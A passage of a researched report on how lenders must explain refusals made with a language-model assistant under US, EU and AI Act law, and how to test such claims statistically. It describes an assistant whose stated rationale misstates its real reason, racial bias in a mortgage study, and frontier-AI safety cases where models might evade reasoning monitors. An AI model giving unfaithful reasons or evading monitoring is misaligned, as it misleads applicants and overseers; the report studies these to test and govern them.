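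For credit scoring, the commentary describes two acceptable methods of selecting reasons and allows any other method that produces substantially similar results. In both, the lender gives as reasons the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average. The average can be taken among all applicants or among those who passed at or slightly above the minimum score. Since the choice of group can change which factor comes first, two lenders with the same scorecard could lawfully send the same applicant different reasons.

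A language model produces no separate score for each factor, so neither method works as described. For decisions made by people, the commentary requires the reasons to relate to the factors in the applicant's record that the decision-maker actually reviewed. If a lender combines scoring with human judgement, the reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed. If her score falls in a grey area and an officer then declines her, the reasons must come from both stages.

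The lending assistant doesn't fit these categories well, because it writes a recommendation in prose and an officer makes the decision. An officer who reads the application and forms her own view can state the factors she reviewed. If she signs the recommendation without opening the application, the bank has to find out what the model's recommendation depended on.

The bank also cannot rely on the credit bureau's explanation. The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires a lender that used a credit score in turning someone down to disclose the key factors that lowered the score, but according to the CFPB, disclosing those factors does not satisfy ECOA. This makes sense for the lending assistant, which may read a credit score alongside a covering letter that the credit bureau never saw.

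### The circulars on complex algorithms, and their withdrawal

The CFPB twice explained how these rules apply to opaque models. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons. The lender cannot defend itself by saying that it does not understand its own method. According to a footnote, explanations computed after the fact with a second technique only approximate the model, so the lender must be able to validate their accuracy, which may be impossible for less interpretable models.

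The argument rested partly on the purpose of the notice. Congress wanted to discourage lenders from discriminating by making them explain their decisions, and to help applicants improve their credit or correct a mistake. An invented reason defeats both aims. For example, an applicant who is told that her credit utilisation was too high may spend a year paying down her cards when she was actually rejected because of her covering letter.

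The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) says that a lender may not tick the closest item on the checklist of common reasons in the CFPB's sample forms if it isn't the real reason, and may not hide the real reason behind a vague one. If an algorithm declined someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an acceptable reason, even if the lender believed her profession mattered because it affected her income. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would have to say something about the type of shop or goods.

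The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). The notice withdrew 67 guidance documents, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). The CFPB wrote that it would now issue guidance only where necessary and where it reduces the burden of compliance, and that it was cutting back its enforcement. It gave no objection specific to either circular and described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

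The withdrawal did not change lenders' legal duties, because the circulars never created any. The CFPB stated in the second one that they impose no legal requirements on anyone outside the agency. Lenders remain bound by the Act and Regulation B, neither of which makes an exception for complicated technology, and the official commentary still calls for the factors "actually considered or scored". A bank should therefore stop citing the circulars as authority in its policies but keep most of the practices they recommended. The CFPB is now a less active enforcer, but other federal agencies, state officials and applicants can also bring claims.

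A larger change to Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026. According to the National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, the CFPB removed liability for disparate impact, where a neutral practice unintentionally disadvantages a protected group. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. These core changes do not include the notice of reasons.

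Advocacy groups have sued to overturn the amendments. The National Law Review's *ECOA's Safe Harbor* explains that the Act protects lenders who follow an official CFPB rule or interpretation in good faith, even if a court later strikes it down. This protection should also help a lender that relied on the commentary when it left out how or why a factor counted.

States can require more. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show declined customers all the data the AI used, and let them correct errors.

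### The right to an explanation in EU data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where the company relies on contract or consent, the person can state their view, contest the decision and demand that a human step in. They can also request "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15(1)(h).

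The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, mainly concerned the meaning of that phrase. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her insufficiently creditworthy. The data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, claiming that a trade secret protected it from disclosing more. It lost in 2019 and the ruling became final, but it still gave CK no further information, and the City of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling.

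The information CK had received was of little use. The agency had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It had also sent her a score showing very good credit standing, although the operator had relied on an assessment that found the opposite. The Vienna court hearing her enforcement case appointed an expert, who thought that she needed her data, the formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The court then asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

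The Court ruled on 27 February 2025 that people in CK's position have a genuine right to an explanation of how the mechanism worked and of the result it produced. It reasoned that a person cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The company must explain, concisely and in plain language, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, so that she can understand which data it used and how they led to the result. If the assessment behind the refusal differed from the favourable score, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it had arrived at the unfavourable result.

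A company cannot meet this duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It also cannot excuse itself by saying that the process is too complicated to explain. Under these two rulings, a lender that uses a language model could not satisfy the Court by providing the model's weights or by stating that nobody understands such models.

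The Court wrote that the Vienna court could find it sufficiently clear to tell CK to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. A lender might tell a loan applicant, for example, "with no missed payments in the past two years, we would have approved you". The lender can establish this by changing the application and running the model again, without examining the model's internal workings. The Court did not rule that such a statement is always enough.

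The Court also found Austrian law incompatible with the GDPR because it excluded access, as a rule, where a trade secret was at stake. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. A bank using a supplier's model may not have the information, so its contract should also cover how the supplier will respond to a request for it.

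These rights apply to decisions based solely on automated processing, but adding a loan officer does not necessarily take a decision outside them. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score draws strongly on it. An authority would probably apply the same reasoning to the lending assistant's recommendations if a bank's officers almost always follow them.

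### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act's right to an explanation covers decisions in which a human plays a real part. Under the text reproduced in RGPD's *Article 86*, a person can use it if a deployer, such as a bank, has based a decision about her on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and she must believe it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies to every high-risk use listed in Annex III except critical infrastructure, so it covers the Act's credit and insurance categories. The deployer must give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making and of the main elements of the decision.

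A bank that bought its system therefore has to answer the applicant itself rather than refer her to the provider. It also has to describe what its own staff did. If the assistant recommended declining and an officer agreed after checking the payment history, the explanation should include both the recommendation and the officer's review.

The right to an explanation applies only where EU law does not already provide it, according to the third paragraph of Article 86, reprinted in *Article 86, EU AI Act*. Where the GDPR already gives an applicant the explanation, Article 86 adds nothing. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, argues in a commentary that the right's practical impact may be limited for this reason and because it covers only high-risk systems. The right still matters for lenders, since many of them have an officer who makes the final decision.

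It is uncertain when the right to an explanation under Article 86 takes effect. The original Act set the date at 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*). The Digital Omnibus then moved the duties on systems such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027, but Article 86 is not one of those duties. It is in a separate chapter, under remedies, in the text as amended in July 2026 (European Commission, *Article 86*). A bank could argue that a right tied to high-risk systems cannot begin before the rules for those systems do. An applicant could reply that Annex III already lists credit scoring and that her right requires nothing more. Until an authority or court settles the matter, a bank would be safer answering requests for explanations.

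### One refusal under three laws

In the earlier example of the applicant with the clumsy covering letter, the assistant recommends that the bank decline her, citing her credit utilisation and missed payments. The officer, who follows nearly every recommendation, signs without reading the application. When the applicant asks why she was declined, the bank reruns her application with one change at a time. The assistant still recommends declining her when her utilisation is set to 30% or her missed payments are removed, but it recommends approval when the letter is corrected. Repeated runs give the same results.

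The table shows how well five possible explanations would probably satisfy the wording of each law. It assesses Article 86 separately, although the GDPR would largely displace it here.

| What the bank tells her | ECOA and Regulation B | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| She did not meet the bank's credit policy | Fails; not specific | Fails; does not show how the bank used her data | Fails; omits the main elements |
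| The assistant's own rationale: utilisation and missed payments | Fails; not the principal reason | Fails; not what the system actually applied | Fails; misstates the main elements |
| "The English in your covering letter" | Probably passes | Probably too little about the procedure and her other data | Too little; omits the assistant's role |
| The letter, the data used, the effect of correcting it, and the officer's part | Passes, with more than the law requires | Probably passes | Probably passes |
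| The model's weights and a complete log of the computation | Fails; states no reasons | Fails; neither concise nor intelligible | Fails; not clear |

An officer would have no reason to doubt the assistant's rationale, since both facts are true and both are common grounds for refusal. Only the rerun shows that the rationale is wrong. A bank that copies such rationales into its letters without testing them will sometimes give false reasons, and it won't know how often.

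A factor may amount to illegal discrimination even if the lender discloses it accurately, as the CFPB pointed out in 2023. Clumsy English is more common among people who grew up speaking another language, so a letter that accurately gives it as the reason for turning down this applicant could prompt a claim that the bank discriminated by national origin. Since July 2026, Regulation B has treated a neutral criterion as discriminatory only if someone designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to favour or disadvantage a protected group. Even if the bank had no such intention, it would be foolish to keep using a tool that turns people down for their grammar.

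### What makes a reason accurate

The rerun showed that the recommendation depended on the letter, but not how the model used it. The model may have treated the errors as a sign of carelessness, or inferred that the applicant was born abroad and marked her down for that. The reason "the English in your covering letter" would be true in both cases, and lawyers have not settled whether that is enough. A factual reading of accuracy requires the reason to correctly identify the facts about the applicant that drove the outcome. An internal reading also requires it to match the considerations that operated inside the model, so the bank would have to disclose that the model inferred a foreign birthplace if it acted on that inference. Neither the US commentary nor the Court's judgment discusses language models.

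Much of the American wording supports the factual reading. The law requires factors, and its examples are facts about the applicant, such as her length of residence or the age of her car. The lender need not say how or why a factor worked against her, which would be odd if the law were meant to disclose the model's inner working. The commentary also accepts several methods of selecting reasons, even though they can produce different lists. In the CFPB's example of an applicant declined for her profession, the acceptable reason was the profession itself, a fact in her application, rather than the income that the lender inferred from it. That example no longer has official status, but it is still a sensible interpretation of "specific".

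Other parts of the same commentary support the internal reading. The factors must be those "actually scored in the system". When a lender combines scoring with human judgement, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed, even if both stages considered the same facts, so it matters at which stage a fact affected the decision. The two approved methods also rely on the applicant's score for each factor, which is internal to the scorecard. A supporter of the internal reading could add that the lender need not tell the applicant how a factor affected the decision, but must know this to be sure that the factor counted at all. The footnote about validating approximations in the CFPB's 2022 circular fits this view, though a lender could also validate an approximation by checking its predictions against the model's behaviour.

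The European texts are just as divided. The Court of Justice of the European Union referred to the functioning of the mechanism and to principles actually applied, and would not let Dun & Bradstreet explain one calculation while the operator relied on another, which fits the internal reading. But the Court also wanted CK to understand which of her data the agency had used, rejected a step-by-step description, and suggested that it could be enough to explain how different data would have changed the result. Article 86 requires an explanation of the system's role in the procedure, which most naturally means its place among the bank's steps, and of only the "main elements" of the decision.

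The factual reading seems better for most refusals. It gives the applicant something she can correct or contest, and a lender can meet it with tests on her own application. It is weakest where the model infers a protected characteristic from an innocent-looking fact, because a truthful statement of that fact would conceal the discrimination that ECOA's notice is meant to discourage. The lender would then need evidence from inside the model, but a lender that rents its model from a supplier usually cannot access the activations.

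## Turning a duty into claims that can be tested

The bank's file on its lending assistant is more useful if it makes narrow claims that a test could show to be false, each naming a version of the assistant, a set of applications, a measurement and a limit. A validator can't test the statement that the assistant "assesses each application on its merits, in line with credit policy", but the instruction "explain how the model reasons" invites statements like it. The bank could instead claim that correcting the spelling and grammar of the covering letter changes the recommendation in no more than 1% of consumer loan applications. If a validator corrects 1,000 letters and 40 recommendations change, the claim is false, and the bank has to fix the assistant or admit that spelling and grammar affect its recommendations. The bank should set the limit before anyone runs the test, because a developer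 who already knows that the result is 4% can choose a limit of 5%.

### Five kinds of claim

Claims about a language model's reasoning fall into five kinds, which need different evidence and different access to the model. The classification is original to this report. In the table, "queries" means the tester can send inputs and read the answers, and "weights" means she can run the model herself and read or change its activations.

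| Kind | Example | Supporting evidence | Access | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | "Of the loans granted on the assistant's recommendation, at most 4% default within a year." | Repayment records | Queries, plus the bank's records | A default rate clearly above 4% |
| Dependence | "Correcting the English in the covering letter changes at most 1% of recommendations." | Pairs of applications that differ only in the letter | Queries | A rate clearly above 1% |
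| Stated reasons | "When the assistant cites missed payments for a refusal, they contributed to it in at least 95% of cases." | Reruns without the cited fact | Queries and the reasoning text | Too many refusals to which the cited fact made no difference |
| Internal process | "The assistant marks down clumsy letters because it infers that the applicant was born abroad." | Measurements of activations, and deliberate changes to them | Weights | Clumsy letters count just as much when engineers suppress the inference |
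| Absence | "The assistant makes no use of national origin." | Thorough searches that find no such use | Queries for a partial search, weights for a fuller one | One confirmed case |

Performance claims are the easiest to test but provide the least information about reasoning. The assistant could stay under the 4% limit even if its recommendations depended on grammar, as long as enough of the people it recommended repaid.

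Dependence claims are enough for the factual reading of an accurate reason, but the internal reading also requires a process claim. Process claims are hard to refute conclusively, even with access to the model's weights. If engineers suppress what they take to be the inference about birthplace and the output doesn't change, the claim could still be true, because they may have suppressed the wrong activations.

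Tests can also wrongly reject a stated reason when another reason was enough to produce the same decision. If high utilisation and missed payments would each be enough for a refusal, removing only one does not change the decision, even though both counted. The validator has to remove them separately and together before calling the rationale false.

No amount of testing can establish an absence claim completely. Suppose the validator changes the stated country of birth in 1,000 applications and no recommendation changes. If the true rate of change were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)^1000, which falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about 0.3%. The test is therefore evidence against higher rates, but at a rate of 0.3%, about 60 of 20,000 applicants a year would still get a recommendation that depends on their stated country of birth. The test also covers only the birthplace stated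 on the form, and the assistant could infer one from a name or a letter. An absence claim should therefore list the routes that the bank tested and the largest rate that the tests could easily have missed.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

People tend to judge a written rationale by its plausibility (how convincing it sounds), which is no guide to its faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning). Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, think that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model reached the prediction. A less convincing explanation might have made the judge suspicious.

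They argue that people should therefore not rate faithfulness at all. A loan officer can say whether a rationale convinces her, but to judge whether it is faithful she would have to know how the model reached its answer, and then she would not need the rationale. Testers should not compare the rationale with an expert's reasons either, because if the model reached its answer in a bad way, a faithful rationale should show that.

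An explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users who found the highlighted punctuation unconvincing would reject more of the wrong answers, although the highlights have no connection to how the model worked.

The available tests of faithfulness rest on assumptions that may be false. One is that two models which make the same predictions reason in the same way. Testers rely on this assumption when they explain a complex model with a simpler imitation and measure how often the two agree. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives a counterexample. Most models that predict rearrest use age and criminal history but not race. Since both are correlated with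 race in the data, an imitation that does use race could match the predictions fairly well, and it would then wrongly suggest that the original model predicted a person's arrest because he is black. High agreement is therefore only weak evidence that an explanation is faithful, although low agreement is good evidence that it isn't.

Another assumption is that a model reasons similarly about similar inputs. Testers who accept it can refute an explanation method with one pair of near-identical applications that get the same answer but different explanations. To prove the method faithful, they might have to check almost every possible input. An explanation also simplifies, so it must lose some information. For these reasons, Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail on some inputs, and they want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a particular task or group of inputs.

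A bank could report that the model's rationale cited a fact that affected the decision in 93% of refusals for applicants with long credit histories and 70% for those with short ones. Neither rate is high enough to justify copying rationales into refusal letters unchecked, since each applicant is entitled to the true reasons for her own refusal, but the figures show where checking will find the most errors.

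### Assurance cases

A file of tested claims also needs an argument that connects them. An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, and others, including carmakers and hospitals, have since adopted them. The claim always concerns a particular use of the system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines the top claim as the claim that a system is safe enough to deploy "in a given way".

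A small case for the lending assistant might look like this:

- Claim: the quality of an applicant's English has almost no effect on the recommendation.
  - Argument: applicants' own writing reaches the assistant only through the covering letter, so a test that varies the letter captures the whole effect, provided that the test resembles real use.
    - Subclaim: correcting the letter changes at most 1% of recommendations. Evidence: a test report on 1,000 pairs of applications.
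    - Subclaim: the tested applications resemble the ones the bank receives. Evidence: a comparison of loan types, incomes and letters.
    - Subclaim: the bank uses the version it tested. Evidence: the supplier's version log and the bank's own settings.

People tend to leave out the argument. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template in which the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no explanation of why that evidence is enough. In the lending case, a reviewer might notice that the application form has a free-text box for employment history, and the argument would then fail even though every test result was correct.

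Engineers often draw such a case as a flow chart. *Safety Cases* (2024) also allows them to assign a probability to each claim and combine the probabilities. If each of the three subclaims above independently had a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be 86%.

If 40 of 1,000 recommendations change, the first subclaim is false. The bank might then stop sending covering letters and other free text to the model. Its argument would then rest on the system's design, and a reviewer could check the program code without sampling applications. Feakins and colleagues similarly argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, with testing as only one step. They object that safety cases for AI mostly argue that the developer found no serious faults before release. Without a record of how the developer reduced risks during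 development, a safety case can become what engineers call "paper safety", a document that merely approves a decision somebody has already made.

AI developers have begun to apply the idea to training. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers and actions. The paper's guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model acted against its developers' intentions.

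A developer making a case of this kind would claim that a training run is unlikely to cause serious harm because training makes harmful actions rare, containment blocks most of the rest, and monitoring catches any that remain in time. Evidence could include tamper-proof records of agents' activity, which OpenAI recommends, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026). OpenAI also wants developers to hide a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, so that the model does not learn to evade monitoring of its reasoning. OpenAI's guidelines do not cover deployment.

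OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), the commentator thezvi considers the guidelines a good list but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. The doubt is fair, because a list of good practices does not show what the practices establish together or how they could all fail at once. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company had introduced safety cases as one of its processes by November 2026.

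### What a regulator should demand

In *How Actionability Can Build Trust in Generative AI* (2025), Michael Hsu argues that a bank using a language model should show that it can see enough to diagnose a failure and fix it, but should not have to explain the model's inner workings. Hsu was Acting Comptroller of the Currency from May 2021 to February 2025. He compares a conventional model to a mechanical watch because risk managers can open it to find and replace the broken part, which they cannot do with a language model.

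In Hsu's main example, a bank splits a money-laundering investigation into ten prompts. One summarises the transaction, another marks each warning sign as true or false, and the last recommends whether to report it. If the recommendation is wrong, a reviewer looks for the step that failed and rewrites that prompt. This makes the system easier to document, because a person can check whether a given warning sign was present. But another prompt asks the model for a risk score and its top five drivers, with percentage weights. The model generates those percentages as text, and no step in the workflow tests whether the drivers affected the score. Hsu accepts that written reasoning can be unfaithful and that long chains of prompts can become brittle.

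Hsu's approach also depends on somebody noticing failures. Defaults appear late and only among the loans the bank granted, so the bank will never learn from its records that it was wrong to refuse an applicant for her grammar. Testing in advance can also easily miss rare faults. A fault that affects one application in 5,000 has an 82% chance of not appearing in a test of 1,000. Hsu does not discuss late or rare harms. The ability to repair a model is worth demanding, but it does little for people harmed by failures that nobody notices.

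Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, would rather not use opaque models for high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs as well. She argues that a perfectly accurate separate explanation of an opaque model could replace the model, so every such explanation must be wrong in some cases. If an explanation is right 90% of the time, one person in ten receives a false account.

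She also disputes that a model must be opaque to be accurate. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict rearrest, uses more than 130 factors. A model with three rules about age, sex and past offences had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. Simple models also leave less room for clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

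Rudin considers two possible rules. The stricter one would ban an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder one would require firms to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes an even stricter version, in which the firm must prove that no interpretable model performs nearly as well. A firm could never fully prove this, because the claim covers every model anyone could build. The reporting rule is more practical because validators can check the resulting claim, such as "our best scorecard is two percentage points less accurate than the assistant".

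Calling a model interpretable does not make it faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that researchers treated attention, the mechanism a network uses to weigh the words in a text, as inherently interpretable until experiments cast doubt on this. This is less of a worry for a scorecard, because anyone can use its formula to recompute the score.

The more serious limit is that a scorecard cannot take a letter as input. Rudin makes her claim most strongly for structured data, meaning tables of meaningful facts. When she helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the data included free-text repair tickets, and the most accurate predictors were still simple models, but they used features that the researchers had constructed over many rounds of work. A bank could likewise reduce a letter to fields such as "mentions a new job" and check them against the letter, though a person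 or a language model would still have to read it. A scorecard also cannot write summaries. Rudin's argument is therefore a strong reason not to let the assistant judge payment records, which a scorecard handles well, but a weak reason not to use it to summarise correspondence.

*AI Explainability Explained* (2025), by the law firm Debevoise, compares language models with people. A loan officer cannot say exactly how much each factor weighed in her decision, whether her view of the economy played a part, or why she doubted that the applicant's side business would last. ECOA requires only the main reasons. The firm concludes that for most decisions made with generative AI, companies can already provide as much explanation as we expect from people.

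One step in this argument fails because it assumes that a tool can accurately report the reasons for its output, which is the ability in dispute. Debevoise imagines a tool that scores job applicants' CVs and can name the two factors that weighed most heavily, and asks how it differs from a human reviewer. Yet the firm also states that a language model's answer about why it produced an output will almost certainly be inaccurate. A bank would have to test its assistant's stated reasons before claiming that the assistant has this ability.

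People also rationalise. An officer who disliked an applicant's clumsy letter may sincerely tell her manager that she decided on the basis of the missed payments. The manager can question her, compare her answers with her notes and hold her responsible, but questioning the assistant only produces more text that needs testing. The assistant is easier to examine in one respect, because the bank can rerun one application a thousand times with a single fact changed, while an officer would soon recognise the file. A fault in the assistant can also affect every applicant, whereas an officer's prejudice affects only the cases she handles. A regulator who asked only for evidence that officers can also provide would miss these reruns, which are the best evidence available about the assistant.

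### Matching the claim to the stakes

All three proposals are too broad, because the evidence a bank needs depends on what it does with the output. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) defines model risk as an expected cost, calculated by multiplying the probability of each possible situation and output by its consequences and adding up the results. A model whose output nobody uses therefore creates no risk beyond the cost of building it.

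Di Francesco and colleagues apply this to a model that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds. In a test on 246 images, it passed 2 of 64 cracked welds as sound. In their example, a human inspection costs £350 per image, while a missed crack can lead to a failure costing tens of thousands of pounds or more. One option was to send an image to an inspector only if the model reported a serious defect. If cracks were the only defects, this was the best option when more than 87.2% of the welds were sound. With more cracks, it was better to have a person inspect every image. The same error rate can therefore be acceptable on one construction site and too high on another. The calculation assumes that inspectors never make mistakes, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic.

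A bank should decide which kinds of claim to include in a language model's file by how the output will be used, and how strict to make the limits by how serious a mistake would be. A tool that summarises documents for employees needs performance claims, mainly about missing and invented facts. Once the output influences a decision about a person, as in the OCC's higher tiers, the bank should add dependence claims about which inputs should and should not matter. If staff or applicants will rely on the model's reasons, the bank also needs claims about stated reasons, and for a refusal letter it has to test them on that applicant's own case. If the law forbids a factor, the bank needs an absence claim that includes how thoroughly it searched for that factor's influence.

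A process claim is necessary only when the other evidence doesn't settle a question that affects legal compliance or whether serious harm occurs, such as whether the assistant treats clumsy English as a sign of carelessness or of foreign birth. If a bank needs such a claim but can't get the access to test it, the bank should restrict the assistant until the claim is no longer needed, for example by withholding the letters or letting a scorecard make the decision.

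## Testing which inputs change the answer

A bank can test a dependence claim by submitting the same application to its assistant twice, with one fact changed, and comparing the recommendations. The method needs only queries, so it also works on a model the bank rents from a supplier. But a language model may change its recommendation even when the application is unchanged, and the test has to allow for that. If 2% of recommendations change when the same applications are resubmitted unchanged, the claim that correcting the covering letter changes at most 1% of recommendations will fail even if the letter has no influence.

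### Building matched applications

The tester first chooses a factor and decides exactly what changing it means. To test whether the quality of the English affects the answer, she corrects spelling and grammar and leaves every fact alone. An applicant who writes "I am working there since three years" still has the job, but a hasty correction to "I worked there for three years" would mean she had left it. A second person should compare the two versions before anyone runs them.

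The tester also needs an edit that should not matter, such as writing the dates in another format. If this edit changes as many recommendations as correcting the English does, the assistant is sensitive to edits in general. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes similar controls for medical assistants, including a meaningless attribute and a rare word.

The applications should resemble the ones the bank receives. If the records have no useful categories, Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest using software to group the texts by meaning and sampling from each group. Borderline cases are worth adding, because a letter can't change the recommendation for an applicant the assistant would decline anyway. The bank then has to report those cases separately or weight them to match their true share of applications.

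Both versions must cover the same applications. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, nearly missed this when they tested how language models judge job, loan and medical cases. With reworded instructions, Black job applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale. But the Black names there happened to be on weaker applications, and the difference shrank to 0.01 when the researchers compared comparable applications.

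### Measuring the noise

Suppose the bank corrects the letters in 400 applications and 22 recommendations change, which is 5.5%. It then reruns a separate 400 applications without changing anything, and 9 recommendations change, or 2.25%. This second figure is the rerun baseline. The difference is 3.25 percentage points, and its standard error is

√(0.055 × 0.945 / 400 + 0.0225 × 0.9775 / 400) ≈ 0.0136, or 1.36 points.

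The 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, runs from about 0.6 to 5.9 points. It excludes zero, so the letters probably matter. But if the bank had claimed that correcting them adds at most one point to the rerun rate, this test could neither confirm nor refute the claim, because the interval includes values both below and above one. To narrow the margin to one point either way, the bank would need about 2,800 applications in each group. Rerunning the same application ten times would not help much, because it adds information about only that applicant.

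The baseline can be large. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran 16 invented patient cases through a clinical assistant ten times each, compared every pair of runs, and found that the assistant's decisions differed in 8.7% of the comparisons. The rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the researchers had given no criteria. Across six models, the disagreement rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Taking the majority of five answers removed 39% of the disagreement in the main model. Setting the temperature to zero eliminated disagreement in three of the four models the researchers ran themselves, but not in a model hosted by a supplier. A bank therefore has to measure the baseline with the settings it uses in practice.

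A change rate close to the baseline is weak evidence that a factor has no influence, because the change rate exceeds the baseline by exactly the square of the factor's effect on the probability of a decision, as Bellibatlu and colleagues derive. If the assistant declines an applicant with probability *p*, two runs on the same letter disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). Suppose the errors in a letter raise *p* from 20% to 30%. Two runs disagree 32% of the time on the corrected letter and 42% of the time on the original, so the baseline is the average, 37%. One run on each version disagrees 38% of the time. The errors make a refusal ten percentage points more likely but raise the change rate only one point above the baseline (0.1² = 0.01).

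A baseline from only one version can mislead even more. If the errors raise *p* from 80% to 90%, the change rate is 26%, but reruns of the corrected version disagree 32% of the time. The harmful errors then appear to have reduced the noise. The bank should rerun both versions.

Counting the changes in each direction avoids much of this problem. If the letters had no effect, a change from "decline" to "approve" would be as likely as the reverse. Suppose that 17 of the 22 changes went from "decline" to "approve" when the bank corrected the letter, and 5 went the other way. Chance would produce a split at least this uneven only 1.7% of the time. The net effect is 12 of 400 applications, or 3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 0.7 to 5.3. This comparison, called McNemar's test, needs only one run of each version. It can miss a factor that helps some applicants and hurts as many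 others, so the bank should also report the total number of changes.

### When a test finds nothing

As the birthplace example showed, a test in which no answers change cannot rule out a small effect. Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how large that effect could be. If the answer changes in none of *n* pairs, the true rate of change could be as high as about 3/*n* at the 95% confidence level, so 300 pairs with no changes cannot exclude a rate of 1%.

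A bank that tests many factors will also find some effects by chance. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, varied the race and sex of patients across 24 configurations of 17 models and made 1,386 comparisons. At the usual 5% level, about 69 of these would look significant even if race and sex had no effect. No comparison remained significant after correcting for the number made.

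Young and Matthews also ruled out a difference of one point or more in pain ratings on a scale from 0 to 10. For decisions about opioids, they could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points in the smaller of their two studies, so they reported only that they had detected no difference. A bank should likewise claim that a factor doesn't matter only if the whole interval for the factor's effect lies below the limit the bank set in advance.

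Answers varied far more between models than between patients. The same reference patient received the high opioid dose in 6% of responses under one configuration and 93% under another. A supplier's fairness test of a different version, or with different instructions, is therefore weak evidence about whether the bank's assistant is fair.

### The mortgage experiment of 2024

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test of this kind in lending, reported in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*. They took 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, combining two races (Black and white) with three credit scores (640, 715 and 790). They sent each of the 6,000 versions to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo as a new conversation, with the temperature at zero. In the prompt, they listed the loan amount, income, debts, state and race, and asked whether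 to approve the loan and which of 15 interest rates to offer.

To analyse the answers, they fitted the equation

outcome = *a* × credit score + *b* × Black + loan constant + error,

in which each of the 1,000 loans has its own constant. The coefficient *b* therefore compares versions of the same loan. Because it measures a direction, the researchers did not need a rerun baseline to interpret it.

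GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often when the applicant was Black, with a standard error of 0.5. Lowering a white applicant's credit score by about 120 points would have the same effect. It also recommended interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher for Black applicants. The gaps were wider for applicants with weaker credit. A Black borrower with a credit score of 654 and an average loan of $334,000 would pay about $35,700 more in interest over 30 years than a similar white borrower.

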